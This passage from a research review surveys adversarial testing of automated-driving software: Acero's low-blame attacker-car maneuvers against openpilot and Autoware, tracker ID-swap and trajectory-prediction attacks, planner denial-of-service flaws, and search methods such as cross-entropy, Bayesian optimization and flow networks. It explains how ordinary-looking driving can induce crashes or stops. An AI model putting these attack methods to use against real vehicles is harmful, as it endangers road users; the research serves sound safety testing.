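Song and colleagues also replayed the same 28 attacks ten times each with random command errors of up to 5%. The attacks succeeded in 33 of 130 trials on openpilot (25.4%) and 40 of 150 on Autoware (26.7%). The researchers take this to mean that a person who couldn't follow the planned path exactly might still succeed.

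A 5% error seems optimistic for a human driver. It means that someone who should press the throttle to 20% of its range presses it to between 19% and 21%, and few people can control a pedal that precisely. The test also left the timing of the commands and the starting positions unchanged, whereas a person would get both slightly wrong. The result is therefore more relevant to an attacker who programs the attacking car to drive itself.

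Song and colleagues also didn't report how often the attacks succeeded when replayed exactly, which makes the replay tests harder to interpret. Driving software may not respond the same way twice, even in a simulator. If an exact replay worked only half the time, for example, a 5% error would account for much less of the failure than it appears to.

### Did the guidance help?

Acero's main idea is to use the victim car's robustness value to guide the search. To find out whether this helped, Song and colleagues switched the guidance off and ran Acero 100 times for each requirement in the simple scenes. The attacker car's commands still met all the constraints.

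They report that the unguided version found attacks in "1.4% of the test cases (16 out of 700)", and that guidance was therefore 3.5 times as effective. But 16 out of 700 is 2.3%. If the count is right, Acero's overall rate of 4.87% is only about 2.1 times as high, and its rate in the simple scenes, 5.1% (179 of 3,500), is about 2.2 times as high. If the percentage is right instead, the unguided version found about 10 attacks and the original claim holds. Even if the count of 16 is correct, it is so small that the true unguided rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 3.7%.

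Guidance probably did help, then, but by less than the headline figure, and it made runs take longer. Without guidance, Acero doesn't have to rewind the scene to compare commands, so the search itself took about 4 seconds per run instead of 216 to 243. Including start-up, an unguided run on openpilot took about 12 seconds, so roughly 20 of them would fit into the time of one guided run. Unless guidance made each openpilot run about 20 times as likely to succeed, random driving within the constraints would have found more attacks per hour. On Autoware, where starting the software takes most of the time, a guided run took only 1.6 times as long as an unguided one, so doubling the success rate would be worth the extra time. Song and colleagues compare the two versions per run, not per hour.

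The unguided version, in which the car obeys Acero's rules but pays no attention to its target, caused a violation in roughly one run out of 50, so some of these failures don't take much skill to produce. Autoware's failures to notice pedestrians and cyclists are one example.

### Acero and AV-Fuzzer

Other programs searched for dangerous traffic automatically before Acero. *DriveFuzz* (2022) presents a tool that looks for bugs in driving software, including Autoware, and uses how well the car drives to guide the search. The closest comparison is AV-Fuzzer, which Li, Li and colleagues used to test Apollo in *AV-FUZZER* (2020).

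AV-Fuzzer plans whole drives instead of choosing one command at a time. It begins with a set of random scenarios, each listing what the surrounding cars will do and when. It runs them all and scores each one by the smallest safety margin that occurs during the drive:

safety margin = distance the car can travel without hitting anything − distance it needs to stop

AV-Fuzzer tends to keep the more dangerous scenarios. It makes new ones by swapping cars between scenarios and changing individual maneuvers at random. This is called a genetic algorithm because it imitates breeding and mutation. When the program finds a near miss, it searches similar scenarios more intensively. If it stops making progress, it restarts with scenarios unlike any it has tried. It never needs to rewind, because it runs every scenario from start to finish.

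In 20 hours, AV-Fuzzer found 13 crashes that Apollo caused, which Li and colleagues sorted into five types. In the same time, a purely random search found one crash, and a method based on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, found five. After another 180 hours, AV-Fuzzer had found 59 crashes in all, but no new types. Song and colleagues don't report whether Acero was still finding new clusters when they stopped.

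Li and colleagues built AV-Fuzzer to find Apollo's mistakes, so they included crashes in which Apollo hit the car that had provoked it. In one type, a car overtook Apollo, cut in close and slowed down, and Apollo rear-ended it. Acero would reject that maneuver. When Song and colleagues turned off Acero's constraints and ran 100 more test cases on car-following and cut-ins, they got 51 crashes between the attacker and the targeted car, similar to those that AV-Fuzzer finds. Making a driving system crash into the attacker therefore seems much easier than making it crash into somebody else.

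Song and colleagues report that AV-Fuzzer finds only 7 of Acero's 28 clusters, but it supports only car-following and lane-change tasks, which account for 12 of the 28. It found all four lane-change clusters and three of the eight car-following ones. The surrounding cars in AV-Fuzzer can change speed, follow a lane or move to another lane, but they can't make the small steering movements within a lane that, according to Song and colleagues, some of Acero's attacks depend on. It is unclear whether they ran AV-Fuzzer on openpilot and Autoware or only worked out which attacks its commands could express.

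### What has changed since the tests

Both tested systems are now old. Song and colleagues used Autoware.ai 1.14.0. Its release announcement, *Autoware.ai 1.14.0 Released!*, lists the connection to CARLA as a new feature and says that development would later be limited to bug fixes. According to the Autoware Foundation's *Autoware.AI* page, support for all Autoware.AI software was due to stop by the end of 2022, several months before the Acero study appeared. The foundation replaced it with a version built on ROS 2, the second generation of the Robot Operating System.

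The Autoware Foundation acknowledges in its documentation that the old version's modules depended too closely on one another, that test coverage was very low, and that the conditions in which a car running the software could operate were not clearly defined. The missing definition matters because a Level 4 system only has to cope within stated conditions. Some of Autoware's 122 failures may therefore reflect immature software more than any general weakness of highly automated cars.

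Openpilot has changed at least as much. The version described in *openpilot 0.11* still detects lane lines, but only to display them. The network that drives the car no longer relies on them, and it works from the last two seconds of frames, sampled five times a second.

Repeating the tests on current software would take some effort. Song and colleagues could use an official link between openpilot and CARLA, but official support had ended by the time Celik and colleagues did their follow-up work in 2024, so they had to build their own. They also linked Autoware to CARLA, but couldn't run it faster than real time. They describe a search for hostile maneuvers against openpilot but don't report how many they found. Their performance figures come from simpler problems, such as moving through a grid or pushing an object with a robotic arm, so they neither confirm nor update Acero's counts. The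 job may now be easier for Autoware, at least, because version 0.9.16 of CARLA connects to ROS 2 without a separate bridge program (CARLA, 2025).

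## Why does ordinary-looking driving make an automated car fail?

Four members of Song's team read the driving logs for Acero's 28 clusters of similar attacks and sorted the clusters by which part of the victim car's software failed.

| Cause | What the logs showed | openpilot clusters | Autoware clusters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked vision | The software detected an obstacle very late or never | 7 | 6 | 13 |
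| Perception or prediction error | The sensors had a clear view, but the software mislabeled an object, lost track of it or forecast the wrong path | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Planning error | The software had a correct picture of the scene, but the car still crashed | 0 | 5 | 5 |

These counts depend on some judgment calls. Song and colleagues identified blocked vision by a late or missing detection, so a detector's failure to notice an object in plain sight could be counted as blocked vision. They also count a wrong forecast as a perception error, whereas *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, treats attacks on trajectory prediction as attacks on planning. Song and colleagues don't report how often the four people agreed.

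### Losing sight of the road

Openpilot crashed at the bend because it has a short camera memory and matches the speed of the car in front, both reasonable design choices. It slowed down behind a car that was hiding the curve, and when that car drove on, Openpilot did not recognize the curve from the new images in time. A map might have helped, as Autoware's fixed route did at the roundabout.

In other cases, the attacker car hid an obstacle instead of the road. Song and colleagues put a cluster in this group if the software first detected the obstacle about one second before impact. At highway speed, no planner can make up for such late detection. A car travelling at 25 m/s needs 39 m to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², but one second before impact a stationary obstacle is 25 m away. Even if the car brakes immediately, it will hit the obstacle at 15 m/s (54 km/h).

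Glare can also hide a car. In one attack on openpilot, sunlight reflected off a wet highway and left bright white patches in the victim car's camera image. The attacker car moved into one of these patches, so openpilot detected it only when it was close, then steered away and hit the highway barrier. The attack is hard to repeat because it worked only when the road was wet and the sun was overhead but not behind the victim car. Radar might have detected the attacker car sooner because glare doesn't affect it, but openpilot had only cameras in these tests. Song and colleagues' results list every car-following violation as a collision with another vehicle, which doesn't match this description of a barrier crash.

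### Mixing up two vehicles

In one of the Autoware attacks, a police car had stopped directly ahead of the victim car. Autoware correctly identified both the police car and the attacker car. When the attacker pretended to change lanes, Autoware predicted that the attacker car would turn right. As the attacker car passed the police car, Autoware transferred this prediction to the police car. Autoware therefore predicted that the stationary police car would turn out of the way, and the victim car drove into it.

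This may happen because of how the car tracks objects. Many trackers first use a detector to draw a box around each object in the latest image. They then predict each known object's new position, usually by assuming that it has kept the same speed and direction. To work out which box belongs to which known object, they compare the predictions with the boxes and choose the pairing with the smallest total mismatch.

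An object that changes speed near another one can cause the tracker to confuse the two, because the tracker's predictions are based on constant speed. Suppose the tracker is following objects A and B, and the mismatch between a box and a prediction ranges from 0 (a perfect fit) to 1 (no overlap). If the correct pairing has mismatches of 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B, the total is 1.3. If A's box fits B's prediction with a mismatch of 0.4, and B's box fits A's prediction with a mismatch of 0.6, the total is only 1.0. The tracker picks the pairing with the lower total, so each object inherits the other's history.

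*Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that searches for movements with this effect. In the CARLA driving simulator, the movements fooled a tracker called SORT in every one of the main tests. They also fooled five other trackers in 45% to 93% of runs, depending on the tracker and the scene. When two pedestrians crossed paths at random, the trackers mixed them up in at most 16% of runs.

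Wang and colleagues also asked people to perform simplified versions of the movements in front of real cameras, including one on the hood of a Toyota Prius. The movements succeeded in up to 45% of attempts, compared with up to 20% for ordinary crossing paths. No attempt worked against one tracker, StrongSORT, in five of the six settings. The researchers counted a real-world attack as successful if either person took over the other's identity, but required a lasting swap in simulation, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

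This is some of the little real-world evidence that movement alone can confuse driving software, but it covers only the tracker. The people in the real-world trials were on foot, and the researchers analyzed the recordings afterwards instead of letting the tracker control a car. A swapped identity is a likely but unconfirmed explanation for the police-car crash. Song and colleagues report that the forecast moved from one vehicle to the other, but not whether the tracker had swapped their identities.

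### Wrong forecasts from a believable past

Prediction can fail even when the tracker keeps every vehicle separate. The predictor is usually a neural network that predicts a vehicle's path from a few seconds of its past positions. It learns from recorded traffic which small movements tend to come before a turn or a lane change. An attacker can try to make those movements and then do something else.

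Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, carried out what they describe as the first such attack to take real-world constraints into account. They started with recorded paths and had a program shift each past position by up to 1 m to make the forecast as wrong as possible. The program kept the speed, the acceleration and the rate at which the acceleration changed within three standard deviations of their averages in the data. Depending on the attacker's aim, it could increase the overall error or push the forecast in a chosen direction. For an attack to the left, it tried to increase this average:

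leftward error = (1/T) × Σ (pₜ − sₜ) · lₜ

Here pₜ is the predicted position at step t, sₜ is the position the vehicle reaches, lₜ is an arrow of length 1 pointing to the vehicle's left, and T is the number of steps. A large value means the forecast drifts left while the vehicle drives straight.

Zhang and colleagues tested three predictors on three sets of recorded traffic. The attacks increased the average distance between the forecast and the real path by 167%. In 62.2% of attacks, the forecast was off by more than half a lane (1.85 m) in the direction the attacker wanted. An attacker who could only submit paths and read the forecasts did about as well as one who could see inside the predictor. Small changes often worked too, and on one dataset, limiting each shift to 20 cm still increased the average error by 86%.

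Misleading the car for longer was harder. On the same dataset, 53.6% of attacks on a single forecast caused an error of more than half a lane, but only 22% did when the attacker had to mislead every forecast for three seconds. The longer test matters because a car updates its forecasts continually, and its planner may correct a brief mistake before it does any harm.

Zhang and colleagues examined the effect of a bad forecast when an attacker drives straight ahead beside the AV. Slightly altering the attacker's path increased the forecast's average leftward error from 0.18 m to 1.27 m, so the attacker appeared to be changing lanes into the AV's path. Under Apollo's planning rules, the AV would then brake at 12 m/s², which is harder than most cars can brake and could cause a rear-end crash on a highway. Zhang and colleagues also reproduced the attack on Apollo 6.0 in a simulator.

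*AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) used a model of how a car moves to make the altered paths more realistic. Its attacks still increased prediction error by more than 50%, and in simulation they could make an AV leave the road or hit other vehicles.

A real car might not be able to drive all of these paths. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, applied Zhang and colleagues' method to 1,024 left turns by 16 people in a driving simulator. No car could drive the altered paths, which required an average acceleration of more than 30 m/s², about three times that of gravity, and turns with a radius of less than 5 cm.

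Schumann and colleagues then altered the car's acceleration and steering instead of its positions, and required the car to complete almost the same turn afterwards. Without an attack, the average forecast error was 0.115 m. Zhang and colleagues' method increased it to 3.07 m, but the realistic version only to 0.25 m. A realistic attack aimed at the last predicted position increased the average error to 0.58 m.

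The paths in the 2022 study may still have been possible, because the calculated acceleration depends strongly on the time between recorded positions. If a program shifts one position by a distance δ without moving its neighbors, the acceleration calculated at that point changes by 2δ ÷ Δt², where Δt is the time between positions. A shift of 10 cm therefore changes the acceleration by 20 m/s² with the 0.1 s spacing that Schumann and colleagues used, but by only 0.8 m/s² with the 0.5 s spacing of two of Zhang and colleagues' datasets. Wider spacing makes a path easier to drive, but it can also hide what the car would have to do between the recorded points. Errors also had less time to grow in Schumann and colleagues' forecasts, which covered just 1.2 s, compared with 3 to 6 s in the earlier study.

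In another proposed attack, the "false negative collision", the attacker drives toward a collision with the AV while the AV predicts that the two cars will miss each other. This may be more dangerous than a false alarm because the AV might brake too late. But the attacker would also be in the crash, so Acero would reject this attack.

*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) needs less information about the predictor, using only a yes-or-no answer to whether the forecast is wrong by a chosen amount. The program starts with a heavily altered path that produces the error and gradually moves it closer to the original, keeping only changes that still produce the error. It made a vehicle appear to turn, change lanes, speed up or slow down in 41% to 81% of cases. An attacker would struggle to use it directly on the road, because the program had up to 1,000 tries per scene and a passing AV doesn't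 reveal its forecasts. The attacker would need to practice on a copy of the predictor, or one similar enough.

Li and colleagues attacked two predictors from around 2020, using recorded traffic instead of a moving car. Their results still support an earlier finding by Zhang and colleagues that errors are smaller with a map, which gives the predictor information that the attacker can't alter by driving. Against one of the predictors, Trajectron++, 78% of the attacks succeeded without a map and 41% with one.

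### A setting that skipped a check

The planner can make a bad decision even when perception and prediction work. In one Autoware attack, the victim car failed to respond properly when a vehicle in front braked hard. Song and colleagues traced the failure to a setting called deceleration_range. This setting had to be above zero for the planner to look for obstacles it should slow down for, but the default was zero. The same attack failed with the setting at 3.

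Song and colleagues attribute three of the five planning clusters to settings, so better configuration might have prevented those three. But they report repeating an attack with a changed setting for only one safety requirement, and they don't report whether the car then slowed down unnecessarily. They don't explain the other two clusters, which involve oncoming vehicles, in detail.

### Failing by being too careful

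Acero would miss most failures in which a car stops for no good reason, because a stationary car usually stays in its lane and doesn't hit anything. Wan, Shen and colleagues looked for these failures in *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) and called them semantic denial-of-service vulnerabilities, after the attacks that make a website unavailable. "Semantic" means the software keeps running normally but makes a bad driving decision.

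PlanFuzz, a testing tool, needs a rule for when a car should keep driving. For example, objects that are completely off the road shouldn't make a car stop in an empty lane. PlanFuzz adds objects that satisfy the rule to a simulated scene and checks whether the planner stops the car anyway. It uses the planner's code to measure how close each attempt came to causing a stop, then alters the most promising objects and tries again. PlanFuzz gives the planner the true size and position of every object, so a perception error can't be the cause of a stop.

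Wan and colleagues tested the planners in two versions of Apollo and in Autoware.AI 1.14.0, the release that Song and colleagues later attacked. They found nine flaws.

| What triggers the flaw | Number of flaws | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Moving vehicles | 2 | Gives up a lane change (Apollo) or brakes hard for traffic outside its lane (Autoware) |
| A parked vehicle or other stationary object | 1 | Refuses to go around a vehicle that is blocking its lane (Apollo) |
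| A pedestrian | 2 | Stops at an intersection although its path is clear (Apollo) |
| Placed objects only | 4 | Stops in a clear lane (Apollo and Autoware), waits forever at a stop sign (Apollo) or refuses to go around an obstacle (Apollo) |

Only one of the nine flaws clearly fits an attacker who drives a single car. When Apollo was trying to change lanes, a car following close behind in its original lane could make it treat the new lane as blocked. If the attacker kept following, Apollo might never reach its destination. Wan and colleagues describe two cars working together to exploit the other flaw that involves moving vehicles. The remaining seven are evidence of how planners fail, but an attacker would exploit most of them with cardboard boxes, parked bicycles or people on foot.

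Many of the flaws come from safety margins that ignore the situation. Both Apollo and Autoware keep a fixed distance from stationary objects beside the lane. With an object on each side, right at the edge of the lane, the planner calculates the space it can use like this:

usable width = lane width − 2 × safety margin

In a narrow lane, the calculated space can be narrower than the car, so the planner treats an empty lane as blocked. In a simulation of the complete Autoware system, the car stopped for cardboard boxes that were well off the road. It was still there about 30 minutes later, and the researchers confirmed from the code that it would never have moved. One flaw had a simpler cause, an apparent programming error in how Apollo checked whether something was blocking its view.

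Wan and colleagues argue that companies have good reason to make their cars cautious, because a single fatal crash can lead to lawsuits or end a business. A smaller safety margin would prevent some unnecessary stops but leave less room for error when an object really is in the way.

A car that stops for no reason is mostly a nuisance on a quiet street, but it is more dangerous on a highway exit ramp, where the driver behind may not expect it and may be unable to stop in time. A car that stays put can also force others into the oncoming lane or block a fire station's exit. The false lane change in Zhang and colleagues' study is dangerous for the same reason as a stop on a ramp, although the mistake in that case begins in prediction.

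### Do planners that learn to drive have the same weaknesses?

Wan and colleagues left learned planners out of their 2022 tests because they considered such planners experimental. Since then, openpilot has switched to a learned planner, and many researchers now work on end-to-end planners, which turn camera images into a driving path without a fixed safety margin or a deceleration_range setting.

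*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that reconstructs realistic camera images from recorded drives and puts another vehicle on course for a collision. The simulation is closed-loop, meaning that the car follows the planner's decisions and the next images change accordingly. SparseDrive crashed in 28.0% of the tests and DiffusionDrive in 37.5%. DiffusionDrive crashed in about 7% of the tests with stationary vehicles, 57% of those with vehicles approaching from the front and half of those with vehicles coming from the side.

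In about 96% of the crashes, the planner had detected the other vehicle. Seyam and colleagues counted a vehicle as detected if the planner's perception found it at least half the time while it was 5 to 35 m away. Stricter and looser limits put the share between 89% and 98%. They conclude that these planners mostly fail at deciding what to do, and suggest the reason is that dangerous encounters are rare in the recordings the planners learn from.

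This seems to contradict Song and colleagues, who attributed only 5 of 28 clusters to planning. Part of the difference comes from how the studies define a planning failure. Autoware detected the police car before hitting it, so Seyam and colleagues would have counted that crash as a planning failure. The tests also differ, because Acero's attacker could hide an obstacle from the victim car, while the threatening vehicle in NeuroNCAP is usually in view. The 96% figure therefore doesn't show that end-to-end planners can cope with blocked vision. These planners also depend on cameras, and Seyam and colleagues didn't test an attack like the one at the bend.

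To improve the planners, Seyam and colleagues generated dangerous scenes aimed at each planner's weaknesses. Finding these scenes by trial and error would be slow. Each attempt would involve altering the other vehicle's path slightly, creating new camera images and checking whether the planner came closer to crashing. Creating the images for one scene takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor, and each attack might need 60 attempts.

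They avoided this by building a stand-in for each planner. They copied the part that chooses the path, kept it unchanged, and attached a small new network that feeds it the true positions of vehicles and lanes instead of camera images. They trained the new network to match both the information that the planner's perception normally supplies and the path that the planner would choose:

training error = λ₁ × (difference in information)² + λ₂ × (difference in path)²

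The two λ values set how much each difference counts. Because the stand-in works without images, a program can quickly calculate how a small change in the other vehicle's steering or acceleration affects the danger. The program then adjusts these controls step by step to bring the two vehicles together.

A search like this tends to find the same attack repeatedly, so Seyam and colleagues used MAP-Elites, which sorts attacks into a grid and keeps the best one in each cell. Their grid had 25 cells, arranged by the angle of approach and the gap between the two vehicles' arrival times at the meeting point. The best attack in a cell was the one that came closest to the planner's car, and they kept one attack from each starting scene. Most attacks on DiffusionDrive were cut-ins, while those on SparseDrive also included head-on approaches and sudden braking in front of the car.

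For each attack, the researchers ran another search for a path that would have let the planner's car escape after a one-second delay. They discarded the 15% of attacks with no such path, so that the planners would train only on situations they could have escaped. They then created images for 50 scenes per planner. The stand-ins were useful but far from perfect. The real SparseDrive hit the attacking vehicle in 32 of its 50 scenes, and the real DiffusionDrive in 26.

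Training on a mix of these scenes and normal driving reduced SparseDrive's crash rate from 28.0% to 12.2% and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 19.2%. These are averages over three training runs, and DiffusionDrive's results varied considerably between runs. The gains were smaller when each planner trained on scenes designed for the other. DiffusionDrive's crash rate then fell only to 30.8%. The difference was smaller for SparseDrive, whose rate fell to 15.7%. A defender would therefore do best to search for each planner's weaknesses separately, and an attacker who practices on a different planner from the target's may find fewer attacks that work.

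The trajectory-prediction studies mostly rely on recorded traffic, and results from recordings can be a poor guide to what happens when the car is driving. Seyam and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive on dangerous scenes that weren't aimed at any planner, and it then had the lowest crash rate in a test that replayed fixed scenes. In NeuroNCAP, where its decisions moved the car, it crashed in 38.8% of tests, slightly more often than before the training.

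The study's implications for security are also narrower than its crash rates suggest. The other vehicle tries to hit the planner's car and doesn't have to avoid blame, so Acero would discard these attacks. The scenes contain only one hostile vehicle and no pedestrians or cyclists, and both planners are research models. Seyam and colleagues don't report searching for new attacks on the retrained planners, as a determined attacker would do next.

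They also do not test for excessive caution. In a side experiment, they trained DiffusionDrive on simple scripted scenes where the correct answer was always to brake as hard as possible. Its crash rate fell to 33.1%, not much worse than the 30.8% it reached when trained on the same scenes with a calculated escape path. Stopping usually works when there is only one threatening vehicle and no cross traffic. Their main training hardly changed how the planners drove in ordinary recorded traffic, which is reassuring, but those recordings contain nobody trying to make the car stop.

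## How do the search methods compare?

Acero builds an attack by choosing the best next command at each step. Other methods consider a whole drive at once or learn from thousands of earlier attempts. Which method performs best depends heavily on what the researchers measure.

### Why failures are hard to find

In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker car up to 40 steps on a two-lane road with one other vehicle. At each step the car could speed up, slow down, carry on, or move one lane to the left or right, so 40 steps allow 5⁴⁰, or about 10²⁸, possible sequences of actions. No simulator can run more than a tiny fraction of these, especially when each run takes minutes, as it did for Acero. *SimFusion* (2026) saves time by combining a fast, simple simulator with a slow, detailed one. It found failures up to three times as fast as detailed simulation alone, although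 for Autoware it first needed 7.4 hours to collect training data from both simulators.

Good driving software also fails rarely. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. Another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck, and the researchers added random errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The 2,000 runs took 26 hours, and none ended in a crash. In the same test, the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for following other traffic, crashed in 40.1% of runs. Many attack studies test their attacks on simple formulas like this one, so their failure counts may be a poor guide to how often commercial software fails.

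Many optimization methods rely on a gradient, which measures how a small change to each input would alter the result. Driving simulators usually don't supply one. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues add that the robustness value isn't a smooth function of the attacker's actions. Seyam and colleagues avoided this problem by using their stand-in planners, but they needed access to the real planners' internals. Without a gradient, a search has to use past results to choose what to try next, and it can get stuck on a drive that is more dangerous than any similar drive but still harmless.

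The attacker's constraints make the problem harder still because they rule out the easiest ways to cause a crash, such as ramming the victim car.

### Cross-entropy search

Cross-entropy search starts with a probability distribution over the attacker's possible choices. It draws a batch of samples from the distribution, simulates each one and keeps the most dangerous, usually the top 1% to 20%. It then fits a new distribution to those samples and draws the next batch from it.

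Suppose a single number from 0 to 100 describes the attacker's maneuver. The search spreads its first 100 samples across the whole range, and the ten most dangerous lie between 60 and 80. It then draws most of the next batch from that narrower range. If the ten most dangerous in that batch lie between 68 and 74, the search narrows again. Because it only ranks the samples, it can make progress before any of them causes a crash.

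The method was originally a way to estimate how often rare events happen, as Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain. For that purpose, each failure gets a weight:

weight = probability in real traffic ÷ probability in the search

If the search makes a situation 50 times as common as it is on the road, each resulting failure counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. A search for attacks can skip this weighting because an attacker picks the maneuver on purpose.

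Cross-entropy search uses only one score from each drive and ignores what happened during it. It also tends to use distributions with a single peak, so if maneuvers with values near 20 and near 70 were both dangerous, it would probably converge on one group and lose the other.

It works best when a few numbers describe the whole maneuver, which usually means giving the attacker a template. In the D4 study, for example, the attacker could follow a wave pattern, and the search chose only its frequency and strength. Searching over two numbers is much easier than searching over a separate pedal command for every instant, but the search can't find a maneuver that doesn't fit the template.

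### Bayesian optimization

If one simulation takes several minutes, it is worth spending a few seconds choosing the next one carefully. Bayesian optimization does this by building a rough statistical model of how the danger depends on the attacker's choices. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, describe the steps:

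1. Simulate a few scenarios spread across the possible range, about two to five for each parameter.
2. Fit a model to the results. This is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar scenarios have similar results. For every untried scenario, it gives an estimate of the danger, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ.
3. Use μ and σ to choose the most promising scenario.
4. Simulate it, add the result to the data and go back to step 2.

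One way to choose in step 3 is to calculate each scenario's chance of beating the most dangerous result so far:

chance of improvement = Φ((μ − best so far) ÷ σ)

Φ converts the number in parentheses into a probability, using the bell curve. Suppose the best danger score so far is 0.5. Scenario A has an estimate of 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.05, so its chance of improvement is Φ(−2), or about 2%. Scenario B has a lower estimate, 0.2, but an uncertainty of 0.3, so its chance is Φ(−1), or about 16%. The search tests B because its greater uncertainty outweighs its lower estimate. Awasthi and colleagues mainly used another rule, Thompson sampling, which randomly draws one possible danger function from the model and tests the scenario where that function is highest.

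Awasthi and colleagues tested a motion planner on a straight two-lane highway and found its failures, such as leaving the road, with about 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than a full grid of parameter values needed. A full grid is easy to beat, though, because ten values for each of six parameters already require a million runs. They also stopped the search once it had found a failure in every cluster that the grid had revealed, so a tester without the grid's results wouldn't know when to stop.

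Gaussian processes work poorly with many parameters or many trials. With many parameters, most possible scenarios are far from any already tried, so the model has little data for predicting their outcomes. According to *AutoODD* (2025), many directions then look equally promising and the search becomes short-sighted. An attacker who chooses a new pedal position at every instant creates this problem, because each position is another parameter.

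### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program practices driving the attacker car. At each step it observes the traffic, chooses an action and receives a reward, and over many drives it learns which actions tend to lead to higher rewards. The result is a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Unlike a fixed list of commands, the policy can adapt if the victim car does something unexpected.

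The program can learn from each step of a drive because it estimates what every action is worth:

value of an action = immediate reward + γ × value of the best next action

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Humeniuk and colleagues gave 30 points for a crash that met their conditions and set γ to 0.95. An action that leads to such a crash ten steps later is worth about 18 points (30 × 0.95¹⁰), so the program can learn to prepare an attack well in advance.

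Reinforcement learning is flexible, but it often needs a great many drives, and small changes to the training can make it fail. Warner and colleagues tried different learning rates, which control how far the program adjusts after each batch of experience, and two of the rates cut the share of runs that ended in a crash from 96% to 3%. Awasthi and colleagues object that the attacker must be retrained whenever the driving software changes.

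The program also has no control over where the cars start. Humeniuk and colleagues made up for this by replaying its successful commands while using a genetic algorithm to vary the cars' starting lanes, positions and speeds. With the same total number of trials, they found 60% to 70% more qualifying failures than with reinforcement learning alone. Their attacker car was involved in every collision, so Acero would have rejected all of these attacks. But the same approach could help find low-liability ones.

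Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely way a system can fail. The program earns the logarithm of each disturbance's probability and pays a penalty if the run ends without a failure:

total reward = Σ log(probability of each disturbance) − penalty if nothing fails

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Three disturbances that each have a probability of 0.1 have a combined probability of 0.001. One disturbance with a probability of 0.001, followed by two with a probability of 0.5 each, gives 0.00025. If both sequences cause a crash, the program ranks the three mildly unusual events higher.

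Researchers first used adaptive stress testing on an aircraft collision avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, discovered likelier failures than a tree search did, and with less effort. But Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the method tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided, and to find the same types repeatedly. They found a wider range of crashes by adding knowledge about driving to the reward.

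An attacker chooses a maneuver deliberately instead of waiting for it to happen by chance, so the most likely failure isn't necessarily the best attack. Likelihood could still be useful if the probabilities came from ordinary human driving, since the search would then favor maneuvers that look normal.

### Generative flow networks

Celik and colleagues chose generative flow networks because they wanted a variety of attacks, not just the most severe one. Reinforcement learning tries to get the highest reward it can, and He, Chang and colleagues note that it often converges on a single solution. A flow network instead learns to produce each solution in proportion to its reward:

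probability of a maneuver = its reward ÷ total reward of all maneuvers

Suppose three maneuvers have rewards of 10, 9 and 1. A program that maximizes reward would settle on the first. A fully trained flow network would produce them 50%, 45% and 5% of the time.

The network builds a maneuver one action at a time, and the name comes from picturing the total reward as water that divides at every choice. Nobody knows the total in advance, so the network estimates it along with the probabilities. In the simplest case, where there is only one way to build each maneuver, training reduces this error:

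error = (log(estimated total × probability of the maneuver) − log(reward))²

According to *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), the network can learn from drives that another program chose, as long as that program had some chance of making any possible choice. Researchers can therefore store old drives in a replay buffer and train the network on them repeatedly.

Celik and colleagues struggled with sparse rewards. Nearly every maneuver they tried was harmless and received almost no reward, so the network rarely saw an example worth imitating. The logarithm made this worse. Suppose the network predicts a reward of 0.01 for two maneuvers, but the true reward is 1 for the dangerous one and 0.0000000001 for the harmless one. The error is about 21 for the dangerous maneuver and about 339 for the harmless one, so training would concentrate on getting the harmless one exactly right.

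They started the network from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning, so that it would visit rewarding regions. They also discarded samples with extremely low rewards and trained more often on those with high rewards. This made training more stable, but a network that starts from a reinforcement-learning policy may also start with that policy's blind spots.

Celik and colleagues wrote the program for three driving environments: a single-lane toy road with two victim cars, a simple highway simulator with six, and CARLA with one victim car running openpilot. They then developed three more general remedies:

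- Batch filtering looks for low-value examples that the network is fitting too closely and changes their error.
- A temperature setting encourages the network to explore early in training and to concentrate on high rewards later.
- A modified replay buffer picks old examples by a mix of their reward and their error, so that worthless ones don't crowd out the rest.

The combination outperformed five other versions of flow networks on the grid and robotic-arm problems mentioned earlier and on a mathematical function with several peaks. These results show that the remedies help when rewards are sparse. But the tests included no driving task and no other kind of search method, so they don't show whether flow networks would find more kinds of attack than cross-entropy search or reinforcement learning.

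### Cross-entropy against reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) directly compares search methods in a driving scenario. The attacker drove in front of the victim cars and, as in D4, aimed to make two of them crash while staying clear itself. The victims used ACC and MOBIL, a simple rule for deciding when to change lanes.

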